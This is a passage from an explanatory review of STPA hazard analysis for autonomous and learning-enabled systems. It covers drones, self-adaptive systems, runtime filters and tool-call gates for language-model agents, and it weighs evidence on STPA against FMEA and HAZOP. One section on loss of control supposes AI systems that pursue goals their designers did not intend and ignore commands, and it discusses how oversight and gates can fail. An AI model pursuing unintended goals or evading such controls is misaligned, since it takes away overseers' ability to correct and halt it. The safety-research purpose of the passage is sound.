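| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

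In the easiest test, with one tree and no wind, all 20 flights succeeded, but the drone still came closer to the tree than the minimum distance. This is a good reason to derive tests from hazards, since someone who counted only successful flights would have missed one that was already on the list.

Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. The drone failed on 5% of flights at that wind speed, and it violated its minimum distance in still air. Twenty flights is also a small sample, since a drone that fails on 14% of flights would complete 20 in a row about one time in 20.

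The experiments also show when the policy fails more clearly than why it fails. The team attributes the failures in wind mainly to evasive action that was too weak or too strong, which largely restates the UCA. They acknowledge that they can find correlations but have only a limited understanding of causes, that tests may miss rare cases, and that a real forest may differ from the simulation. They then added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later paper, so it is unknown whether the analysis led to a safer drone.

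### When the controller changes

Analysts can also look for causes in the training process, where people make decisions that can be inspected. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found only two that modelled a system's development as well as its operation. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data or simulations, and for training, evaluating and deploying the network. When they applied it to an automatic emergency brake, one of the new unsafe control actions was a developer designing an incomplete reward. Ordinary STPA could include this too, but only if the analysts included the developer in the control structure.

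DeepSTPA also models the layers inside the network, with less convincing results. One "unsafe control action" is that a layer's settings cause it to extract too little information from its input. This is a design flaw rather than a command that is safe in some contexts and unsafe in others. Some of the resulting requirements, such as training on more varied data, are sensible advice, but no test of the finished vehicle could show a violation. Qi and colleagues rate their method as more comprehensive than STPA, but also slower and more difficult.

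Engineers who retrain a network before releasing it can repeat the analysis first, but they can't do this when the system changes itself while running. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) divide such a system into a managed system, which does the job, and a managing system, which adapts it. In the van, the managed system could be the brake controller, and the managing system could be software that adjusts the braking for wet roads. Diemert and Weber look for UCAs in both, whereas most earlier methods assumed that the managing system would work correctly.

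Their managing system has four controllers: a monitor that collects data, an analyser that assesses the options, a planner that chooses one and an executor that applies it. All four share a knowledge store, which serves as their process model. Analysts classify each adaptation by what engineers can establish about it in advance, and the class determines what the analysts must examine.

| Type | What engineers know in advance | Example in the van | What analysts must ask |
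|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety functions | Sending parcel updates less often | Could collecting data for the change slow down a critical task? |
| I | Every option is safe in all conditions | Choosing between two brake settings that are safe on any road | Could a fault apply a setting outside the approved set? |
| II | Each option is safe in certain conditions | Using a setting that is safe only on wet roads | Could late or wrong data lead to its use on a dry road? |
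| III | Engineers cannot list the options or show that they are safe | Generating new brake settings on the road | Could the switch to a fail-safe setting come too late, or could the goals conflict? |

A network that kept learning on the road would be Type III, so engineers could not rely on approval given before deployment.

Diemert and Weber tried the method on a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 UCAs. In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down and reports this correctly. But the managing system has a wrong model of how the sensor's accuracy depends on the vehicle's speed, so it sets the speed too high and the vehicle records bad measurements.

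These trials show that analysts can apply the method, but none compares it with ordinary STPA on the same systems. The method also needs a managing system with those four parts. If one network collects the data, chooses the change and applies it, analysts again face a controller they cannot divide into parts.

### Human control of AI systems

Several studies apply STPA one level up, to the people who are supposed to control an AI system. The AI is then part of the controlled process, and its opacity limits what those people know about it.

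*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write company code. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. The system boundary is the company, so the study treats harm to society as a loss for a higher-level stakeholder. The three controllers are a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, and the main controlled process is the company's code. The agent is also a controlled process, because the engineer directs it.

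The study concentrates on the hazard that safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. The system must detect any such mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. One unsafe control action (UCA) is that the oversight team stops an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The decision to stop it may have needed slow approvals, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. Neither cause involves a component failure, and testing the model by itself would not reveal them.

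A related analysis of published safety frameworks found a gap like the one in the van's SC-4. The frameworks identify who can expand a model's deployment but not who can reduce it. A company may have assigned this responsibility without publishing it, and the analysis was done without access to operational data.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler and more general structure, with human controllers and an operating system that contains AI. It sorts the possible causes of loss of control by their place in the control loop.

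| Part of the loop | Examples of causal factors |
|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Constraints are missing or out of date; people depend on the system too much to restrict it; they relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet; they react too slowly |
| Process model | People misjudge the AI's goals or abilities, or do not realise that conditions have changed since its training |
| Controlled process | The AI has different goals or priorities from those its designers intended, and does not carry out some commands |
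| Actuators and sensors | Commands or feedback are late, missing or wrong |

The process model row covers cases where people overestimate a system and give it a job it cannot do, or underestimate it and rely on safeguards designed for a weaker one. The controlled process row also includes a case where not following a command is safer, because following it would violate a constraint.

The table gives analysts prompts for the fourth step, but it does not indicate which causes are likely. Barrett and colleagues leave out systems that modify themselves, AI systems that act as controllers, and interactions between several AI agents, so their framework does not yet cover the van's own network. They demonstrated the framework only on a hypothetical case and consider it an open question whether it would work for AI far more capable than people. Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis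 for Frontier AI using STPA* that the method can identify causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss. *From Silos to Systems*, a 2024 guideline for applying STPA to AI, covers development as well as operation.

### Enforcing constraints outside the network

Any of these analyses may produce constraints that nobody can verify. "The network must not move the van while a person may be beneath it" is clear, but no set of tests can cover every situation. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, note that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The usual reply is that engineers need to prove much less about the network if a simpler system checks its commands before they reach the wheels.

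Their study concerns a proposed flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A separate filter would keep it clear of the other aircraft and inside the permitted airspace. The filter receives the network's desired command, u_des, and chooses the command u that minimises

‖u_des − u‖²

among all commands that satisfy the safety limits. In other words, it passes on the network's command if that is safe, and otherwise substitutes the closest safe one.

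The limits have to look ahead, because an aircraft at exactly the minimum distance may already be closing too fast to avoid a collision. For the van approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple limit would be

d − v²/(2a) ≥ m

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the van's speed, a the deceleration that its brakes can achieve and m the minimum distance. Suppose the van is travelling at 30 km/h, a is 5 m/s² and m is 2 metres. The filter must then start braking at least 8.9 metres from the obstacle. On ice, where a might be only 1 m/s², it must start about 37 metres away.

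The filter therefore has its own process model, which includes a value for tyre grip. Engineers can read and test this model, and it does not change when they retrain the network. But if the grip value is wrong, the van may hit the obstacle even though the filter worked as designed.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore applied STPA to both the filter and the network. The filter must correct dangerous commands, keep its manoeuvres within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot, and intervene only when necessary. If it fails, it must alert the safety pilot on board and hand over control. The designers also have to decide how many missed dangers and false alarms they can accept. The analysis showed the need for a check that the aircraft starts far enough from the boundary and the other aircraft, since the filter might otherwise be unable to prevent a violation.

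The filter does not prevent every hazard. For example, it does not keep the aircraft out of the other aircraft's jet wash, so the safety pilot has to know this and watch for it. A driverless van has no safety pilot to watch for hazards its filter misses. The study was also done before the system was built, so it provides requirements for the filter but no evidence of how well it would work.

### Rules for agents that use tools

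The same approach can work for software agents based on language models, which act by calling tools such as email programs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, although each tool worked as intended.

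The team derives rules for the agent in three stages:

1. They derive losses from what the stakeholders value, as in ordinary STPA. The losses include a leak of the user's private information and late notice of changes to colleagues.
2. They look for behaviour that could cause the losses, and write requirements to prevent it.
3. They turn the requirements into rules that a program can check. One is that an email must not contain event details that are private to its recipient. Another is that an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

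The example is a light version of STPA because it does not go through the four types of UCA. A fuller analysis might have covered, for instance, what happens if the agent notifies people before the change has gone through.

A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call. Depending on the rules, it would block the call, allow it, ask the user or require a further call. The separation matters because a rule in an agent's instructions can lose its effect. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift" and describes how it can happen as agents summarise information and delegate work.

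Doshi and colleagues checked their rules with Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for counterexamples. Alloy quickly found a sequence of calls that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. Alloy checks every sequence up to a set length but none beyond it, and the result depends on correct labels for which data is private. The team had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closer to a working system by tying each principle for a language-model tool to a point in the tool's code that enforces it.

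### What outside enforcement leaves uncovered

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what a gate can achieve if it checks each of an agent's actions before it is carried out. If its data is correct, a gate can enforce some rules exactly, such as a daily limit on payments to one recipient. Other rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal information to strangers. Enforcing that ban requires a judgment about what counts as personal information, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

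Suppose one email in 1,000 contains personal information, and the judge misses 5% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 emails, it lets five leaks through and blocks about 2,000 harmless messages. A stricter setting would reduce the leaks but block more harmless messages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also describes this trade-off. The calendar rules need less of this judgement because they treat all event details as private from anyone who is not attending, even when sharing them would do no harm.

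The van's designers face the same choice. A relay can reliably stop the motor whenever the contact sensor reports a contact, but recognising a person's legs in a camera image takes judgement, and probably another neural network. The van's definition of when a person "may" be beneath it helps because a recorded contact is easy to check. However, the definition's other condition still relies on perception, since it requires that someone came close and the sensors did not detect them leaving.

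Gates are also better at stopping a wrong action than at supplying a missing one. Ray proves that no gate of this kind can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without interfering with some sequences that obey the rule. Once the agent has made the payment, the gate cannot reverse it. Similarly, under the calendar rule about notifying attendees, a gate can block every other action until the agent sends the emails, but it cannot make the agent send them. A monitor that could only block the van's commands would not help if the network failed to brake. The monitor would need its own connection to the brakes, and it might then stop the van on a level crossing.

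Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray shows that error rates from recordings of an agent without a gate may not predict how the agent and gate will perform together. The van's network might also behave differently after the filter overrides it, so engineers need to test the network and filter together.

Another objection is that engineers can write rules only for dangers they have thought of. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) criticises rules derived from STPA because they require a list of hazards at design time, and proposes checking each action against a policy and the current state of the system. But someone still has to write the policy, so this approach also requires foresight. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that writing such rules also takes precise manual work and that checking them uses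 computing time. Experiments like those in RL-STPA can uncover failures that nobody had predicted, which engineers can then turn into new limits, but they will still miss failures in conditions that nobody tried.

A filter works only if at least one available command is safe. When a person is beneath the van on a level crossing, none is, because moving could injure the person and staying put could leave the van in the path of a train. The filter would have to intervene earlier, before the van enters the crossing.

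## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

A filter can enforce only the limits that somebody thought to set, so it matters a great deal whether STPA reveals dangers that engineers would otherwise overlook. Leveson and Thomas make a strong claim about this, based on comparisons with FMEA, FTA and similar methods. Their argument has three premises:

1. In every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found.
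2. It also found many more, often involving software or no failure at all.
3. The extra scenarios matter. In some cases analysts did not know that the system had had an accident, and only STPA found the cause.

If all three are true, switching to STPA benefits a team and has no drawbacks. But the Handbook does not give the data. Its footnote refers readers to talks at MIT's STAMP workshops, and according to the preface, a practical guide did not need references to other work.

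Published comparisons often use "hazard" more loosely than STPA does. Most methods would start from much the same short list of hazards in STPA's sense. They usually differ in the causes they find, or in the requirements they find that would prevent those causes.

### Does it find everything the older methods find?

In theory, an STPA should cover everything in an FMEA. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues carried out an FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system and compared it with a 2014 STPA of the same system. The system warns the driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One controller estimates the risk of a collision, another operates the brakes, and a third controls the engine's torque.

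They concluded that the two methods gave similar results. But according to the literature review in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, the STPA found more hazards caused by software errors and the FMEA found more caused by component failures. If both analyses described failures in similar detail, the STPA must have missed some that the FMEA found, which contradicts the claim that STPA found everything in every comparison. The same review repeats that claim, with five references, in the sentence before it describes this comparison. Leveson and Thomas may not have known of the counterexample, which appeared only three months before the Handbook.

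The overlap is probably partly due to the kind of FMEA the team used, which covered software defects, faulty interfaces, timing and security as well as hardware. In one example, a defect in the software that calculates brake pressure causes false braking. An FMEA limited to hardware might have overlapped much less with the STPA. The study also covers only one system, with one analysis per method. Sulaman was the first author of both analyses, so the earlier STPA may have influenced the FMEA.

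A comparison from the mining industry also found a lot of overlap. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, ran three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. The workshops dealt with driverless haul trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant. Each group tried four methods:

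- HAZID, a guided discussion of hazards and the controls against them
- FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are
- SAfER, which asks how people might decide what to do, for example by following a procedure, copying others or guessing
- STPA

Hassall and colleagues report that all four methods produced similar information and that none was enough by itself. The participants also rated each one out of 5.

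| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The differences in effectiveness are too small to mean much with so few people, and the team did not collect the final surveys from the haul truck workshop. Participants had 75 minutes for each method, including the introduction, and most had never used STPA. They always did STPA last, after spending most of the day on the same system, so they may have had fewer problems left to find but a better understanding of where to look. The workshops are reasonable evidence about a first attempt at STPA, but a full analysis takes far longer than 75 minutes.

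Hassall and colleagues also reviewed the literature. They screened more than 600 papers, kept 20, and called the comparisons between traditional and newer methods "quite equivocal". That conclusion is much weaker than the Handbook's claim about "all of these evaluations". A team that replaces its FMEA with an STPA should at least check that it still covers component failures.

### Does it find more?

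The best evidence that STPA finds things other methods miss is a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) recruited 21 students with experience of software in embedded systems and randomly divided them into three groups of seven. The students applied FTA, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and the aircraft warning system TCAS. They worked from step-by-step instructions and design documents, and wrote their results on paper so that differences between software tools would not affect the outcome.

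The students found the three methods about equally applicable, understandable and easy to use, with no statistically significant differences. The methods did differ significantly in effectiveness, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner defined as the number of different software safety requirements that a student identified. Students identified more requirements with STPA, but took longer.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most case studies, because the better students are less likely to have all used the same method. But the measure suits STPA, which is meant to produce constraints on controllers. When the controller is a program, those constraints are software requirements. FMEA is meant to produce a list of failures and their effects. The experiment therefore supports the claim that STPA is better at producing software requirements, but it does not test whether STPA is better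 at finding hazards of every kind. The participants were also students, so the result may not hold for experienced safety engineers.

A more general weakness of counting findings is that the total depends on how finely the analysts word them. The van's UCA-5 covers pulling over when "a person, vehicle or object" is in the way. Splitting it into three UCAs would raise the van's total from 13 to 15 without revealing any new danger. In the air taxi study, for example, the analysts derived 432 requirements and acknowledge that an STPA can produce redundant ones. They had 124 left after removing duplicates and setting aside the less urgent requirements.

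A raw count also includes wrong findings. Suppose experts agree that a system has 40 real dangers. One team lists 100 dangers, 28 of which match the experts' list, and another lists 40, 26 of which match. The first team's list is two and a half times as long but contains only two more real dangers, and someone has to review its 72 wrong entries. Something similar may happen with STPA. In a comparison with two other systems-based methods, analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but the three methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

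The choice of criteria can favour a method too. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aviation safety process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. But the criteria included the underlying model of accidents and the role of humans and software in the analysis, which Leveson designed STPA to handle better. The case study shows where the methods differ, but someone who cared mainly about failure rates would have chosen other criteria. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* defines its evaluation criteria before comparing STPA with another method on a driverless machine, so readers can at least judge whether the criteria are fair.

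### Can it find the causes of accidents that analysts don't know about?

A more informative test is whether analysts who have not been told about an accident can find its cause. A real accident shows that the danger existed, so the number and wording of the findings do not matter much.

Leveson's 2026 paper describes such a test at a fertiliser plant, which Jamal and colleagues reported in 2022. It compared STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the usual method in the process industry. A HAZOP team goes through a design and asks what would happen if conditions deviated from those intended, for instance if a pipe had no flow.

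1. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed a system that removes carbon dioxide. It produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps.
2. After the plant opened, it had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause was a missing requirement: a valve should have cut off the supply of seal gas when a reactor called the methanator shut down.
3. A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. It knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened.

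The HAZOP had not identified the missing requirement. According to Leveson, the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrective actions the plant later needed, although it was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the system less well.

The result also has a plausible explanation. The design lacked a command it needed, and the valve itself did not break. For every command, STPA analysts ask what happens if the controller does not give it, so they can find this kind of omission directly. Leveson lists similar gaps in the HAZOP, including missing feedback, unsafe logic in the automation and conflicting commands from several controllers.

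The result is impressive, but the way researchers choose systems for such tests favours the newer method. If a HAZOP identifies a flaw and engineers fix it, the flaw never causes an accident, so the accidents that remain are the ones the HAZOP missed.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a group of plants has 100 serious flaws, and HAZOP and STPA would each find 90 of them, independently of each other. The engineers use HAZOP and fix the 90 it finds. The other ten cause accidents, and researchers give those cases to STPA teams, who find nine of the flaws. HAZOP found none of those ten, so STPA looks much better even though the two methods are equally good.

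A test on past accidents can therefore show that STPA finds some things the older method missed, but not that it finds more overall. To show that, researchers would also have to check how many of the HAZOP's useful findings the STPA team reproduced. Leveson reports that both methods identified common physical problems, such as a blocked valve, but does not say how many of the 436 actions had a counterpart in the STPA.

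Two details of the study also call for some caution. The STPA team could ask questions about the system, and anyone who knew about the fire might have hinted at it when answering, even if the answers used only older documents. Leveson's reference list appears to name Thomas, the Handbook's co-author, as one of the researchers.

### The aviation authorities' evaluation

Thomas and Van Houdt used a similar design with specialists from the FAA and other aviation bodies. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard development and safety processes. They compared their findings with the accepted results of those processes, and were told only afterward about safety events and vulnerabilities discovered while the systems were in use.

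According to the report, participants found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked. The result is relevant to autonomous systems because the participants were not STPA experts and many of the overlooked problems involved automation or people's assumptions about it. But the main text does not give the number of systems, how many known flaws they had or how many of those the participants missed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The choice of systems may also have the same bias as in the fertiliser study, since the events had occurred despite the standard analyses.

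Most of the published results are opinions. On every survey question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed, and all participants reported that STPA provides a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about human factors and automation. These opinions are informed, since over 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. However, the participants had just taken a course in STPA, and no comparison group had spent the same time on recent training in FTA or FMEA. Van Houdt was also one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA.

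Most participants believed that STPA would catch the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Software on this airliner repeatedly pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. By the time of the survey, the causes were widely known and the project had discussed them at length, although some participants who answered this question had not attended all of the discussions. The answers therefore have the same hindsight problem as the van's UCA-4 and the Cruise collision.

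The air taxi study offers a different kind of evidence that STPA's findings matter. Its analysts checked their 124 high-priority requirements against existing aviation regulations, policies and procedures, and identified 56 as gaps. If regulators agree, those 56 are useful regardless of how many requirements STPA produced in total. But the study did not apply another method to the same operations, so a HAZOP or an ordinary review by the same experts might also have found the gaps.

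### Is it the method or the people using it?

If one team uses STPA and another uses FMEA, the difference between their results could come from the methods or from the teams. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and says that many of the published ones are unfair to STPA. According to her, the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often inexperienced and do the analysis badly. She adds that the examples tend to be simple, so they show little of STPA's strengths in complex systems.

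This criticism is fair, but it can also be used to explain away any disappointing result. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA project has limited success without an experienced facilitator, a role that typically takes years of leading large projects to learn. If supporters judge a team's competence only after seeing what it found, they can dismiss any comparison that goes against the method.

The solution is to judge how well a team carried out the analysis before comparing its findings with the known accidents. SAE's J3307 standard makes this easier. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of an STPA project that was not producing the expected outcomes. The auditors used an evaluation worksheet based on J3307 to review the project's control structures, hazards, UCAs, scenarios and constraints, and interviewed the people involved. They found clear gaps in the process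 and recommended ways to recover. Researchers could use the same worksheet to exclude badly executed analyses from a comparison, provided they applied an equally strict check to the FMEA or HAZOP. Such an audit can show that a team followed the steps, but the team may still have missed important hazards.

For a company choosing a method, the results of ordinary teams are also more relevant than those of the best teams. If STPA beats FMEA only when an expert with years of experience leads it, a company without one might do better with the FMEA its engineers already know.

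### Are the results right, and do analysts agree?

Researchers who test methods like STPA distinguish validity from reliability. A method is valid to the extent that its results are right, and reliable to the extent that it gives the same results when different analysts, or the same analyst on two occasions, apply it to the same system. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, five teams could analyse the van and get the same results, but all forget that someone could be beneath it.

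Hulme, Stanton and colleagues note in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that little formal research has addressed either question for systems-based methods of accident analysis. Researchers usually measure validity by comparing each analyst's findings with a reference list drawn up by experts. The score depends on how many items on the list the analyst found and how many of the analyst's findings were not on it.

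STPA has had mediocre results in this kind of test. When people applied it on two separate occasions, their two analyses agreed only weakly to moderately, and their accuracy was also weak to moderate. Two other systems-based methods did about as badly, so the problem is not unique to STPA. The reference list is also written by experts, so if an analyst finds a real danger that they missed, it counts as an error.

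The evidence about CAST, the STAMP method for investigating accidents, is more encouraging. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 expert analysts spend a total of 180 hours using CAST and two other methods, AcciMap and AcciNet. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, but different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST. The methods did not differ significantly in how well analysts agreed with their own earlier work. This is only indirect evidence about STPA, because CAST analysts start from an accident that has happened, while STPA analysts have to imagine what could happen.

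Agreement can look better than it is if researchers count every judgement equally. Suppose two analysts each judge whether pulling over would be unsafe in 100 contexts. Each marks 20 as unsafe, and ten of these appear on both lists. They agree on 80 contexts, but half of each analyst's UCAs are missing from the other's list. Two people who each marked 20 contexts at random would agree on about 68, so a useful measure has to correct for chance agreement.

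One remedy for disagreement between analysts is to combine their work. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* supports this for Net-HARMS, another systems-based method. Individual participants performed poorly against an expert analysis, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's results. This may be because each additional analyst raises the chance that someone finds a particular danger. If analysts work independently and each has a 40% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 78% with three analysts and 92% with five.

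The figures would be lower in a real team, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Pooling also collects everyone's mistakes. Still, the result is a good reason to have several people look for the van's UCAs separately before discussing them. It also means that comparing one STPA analyst with a large HAZOP team would be unfair to STPA, even if both used their methods well.

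Thomas's fixed wording for scenarios might also improve agreement between analysts, because it gives them the same places to look. In 2023, Sadeghi and Goerlandt proposed a framework for validating an individual STPA analysis.

### What would a fair test look like?

A test that avoided most of these problems might go as follows:

1. Researchers choose a set of systems using their design documents, without knowing which later had accidents or which method the original engineers used.
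2. They give the same documents and the same number of hours to several STPA teams and several teams using another method. The teams have comparable experience with their own methods.
3. Outside reviewers check whether each team carried out its method properly.
4. An editor puts all the findings into the same format, so that judges cannot tell which method produced them, and merges findings that describe the same problem.
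5. The judges compare the findings with accidents, near misses and design changes from the systems' later history. They also count the findings that turn out to be wrong.

Each method needs several teams because, with only one team each, an unusually good team could make its method look better than it is. The first step deals with the bias towards accidents that the older method missed. The last step should include design changes because some of them removed hazards that engineers found before anyone was hurt.

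The fertiliser study comes closest to this among the comparisons described here. Both teams had long experience with their methods and worked without knowing about the incident. But the study involved only one system and one team per method, and the HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire before the STPA began. The Stuttgart experiment had more analysts and assigned them at random, but it did not score their requirements against later accidents.

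Even a large test would lack a full list of hazards, because some flaws in a system may not have caused any trouble yet. Researchers could estimate how many hazards are missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and a second team finds 30, 20 of which the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. The total would then be about 60, twice the 30 it found. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain.

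The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every danger is equally easy to find. In practice, some dangers are much harder to find than others, and both teams are likely to miss the most obscure ones, so the true number remaining would probably be higher than ten. The estimate would be somewhat better if the teams used different methods, because an FMEA team and an STPA team are less likely to miss the same dangers.

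Driverless vehicles would suit this kind of test fairly well. A fleet produces many minor incidents, such as vans stopping in awkward places or braking for no reason, so researchers could score the teams' predictions within months, without waiting for a fatal accident. They would also have to record the company's software updates, since an update may remove a correctly predicted hazard before it causes an incident.

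## Why repeated refinement takes so long

Analysts usually go through the four steps of an STPA more than once. A loss scenario leads to a constraint, which changes the design. The new design may contain commands, feedback or controllers that are missing from the control structure diagram. The analysts then have to update the diagram, look for unsafe control actions (UCAs) in the new parts and work out their causes.

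The van's "release" command is an example. The analysts added it because of LS-2, the scenario in which the record of a collision expires while an injured person is still beneath the van. Under the new constraint, the van stays still until someone has looked underneath and the operator has released it. That leads to another round of analysis:

1. The control structure gains a command and a new source of feedback, the person who looks under the van.
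2. The command has its own UCAs. The operator might release the van while someone is still beneath it (H-1), or might fail to release it when nobody is beneath it and it is blocking a lane (H-2).
3. The analysts look for causes, such as a phone call about the wrong van.
4. They write a constraint: the operator must not release a van until the caller has given the number painted on it.
5. The number is now part of the feedback, so the analysts have to ask what happens if the caller cannot read it in the dark.

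Teams that skip this extra round can miss flaws in their own safeguards. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a significant outage at the company in 2021. A program there reduces the computing quota of internal services that use less than their share. It received wrong feedback about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was notified, and the reduction caused the outage when it took effect. The delay was a safeguard, and analysing it as a new part of the control structure would have given the engineers a chance to notice that it lacked the feedback it needed.

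Whether the rounds come to an end depends on how much each one adds. Suppose a design starts with n commands, and analysing each command leads the designers to add r new ones on average. If r is less than 1, the total is

n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r)

With ten commands and an r of 0.3, the analysts examine about 14 in total. With an r of 0.5 they examine 20, and if r is 1 or more they never finish. The van began with three commands and now has at least seven, partly because its analysts had forgotten some. Later rounds have to add far fewer commands than that for the analysis to end.

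### How fast the results multiply

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a count for a small system with five components and 20 control actions. If each control action has one UCA of each of the four types, there are 80 UCAs. If each UCA has one loss scenario of each of four kinds, there are 320 scenarios. At half an hour per scenario, one person would need 160 hours, or about four working weeks, for the fourth step alone.

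They write that the number of results can grow exponentially, but in their example it is proportional to the number of control actions:

scenarios = 4 × 4 × control actions

Doubling the control actions to 40 doubles the scenarios to 640, so the number of scenarios grows linearly with the number of control actions, not exponentially. The context tables, which are counted separately, do grow exponentially.

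If the work is proportional to the number of control actions, a team that has finished five of its 20 can expect the other 15 to take about three times as long. This estimate is rough because control actions vary a great deal. The van's "pull over" command, for example, has 13 UCAs instead of four.

But the work can grow faster than the number of components. Five components form ten pairs, so two commands per pair would give the 20 control actions in the example. Ten components form 45 pairs, which would give 90 control actions and 1,440 scenarios, four and a half times as many. Few real systems connect every pair, but the calculation helps explain why adding detail to a control structure can create so much more work.

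### From 317 unsafe control actions to 56 gaps

The UK study of electric air taxis, *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, reports counts for every stage of its analysis. Its analysts, from the University of Warwick, examined flights between a heliport in London and Silverstone Aerodrome. The aircraft has a pilot on board and cannot fly autonomously, and the analysts treated it as a single unit without examining its design. Most of the controllers are organisations, including the regulator, the air traffic service and the landing sites.

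| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| UCAs across five control structures | 317 |
| UCAs taken to causal analysis | 110 |
| Causal factors | 377 |
| Requirements | 432 |
| Requirements after merging duplicates | 202 |
| High-priority requirements | 124 |
| Gaps in existing regulations, policies or procedures | 56 |

Leaving 207 of the 317 UCAs out of the fourth step saved the most work. The other 110 produced an average of 3.4 causal factors and 3.9 requirements each. At that rate, all 317 would have produced about 1,090 causal factors and 1,250 requirements. However, nobody knows which causes the omitted 207 would have revealed.

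More than half of the 432 requirements were duplicates. The figure of 202 comes from *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025), which also explains how the repetition arises. In one example, a landing site sends documents to the regulator on time, but they get lost in the post or on a mail server. This could delay the approval of a flight, a temporary change to the airspace and the creation of a temporary airfield. Analysts who work through the UCAs one at a time will find the same cause three times, but a single requirement that the landing site must ask the regulator to confirm the documents have arrived deals with all three.

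Merging duplicates shortens the list reviewers must read, but by then the analysts have already done the repeated work. They could avoid some of that work by grouping UCAs that share the same feedback before looking for causes, though they might overlook a cause that applies to only one UCA in the group.

The study did find things that matter outside its own subject. Of the 56 gaps, 27 also apply to helicopters that are already flying.

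### How the team decided what to analyse first

*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the 110 UCAs. The team gives each UCA a severity score, from 20 if everyone could die down to 1 for a slightly degraded mission. It multiplies this score by the controller's impact factor, which depends on the controller's height in the control structure and ranges from 6 for the regulator to 1 for the pilot. Separately, experts score each UCA on five criteria, such as how hard it is to detect and whether regulations already deal with it. The two results place the UCA on a grid with five priority levels.

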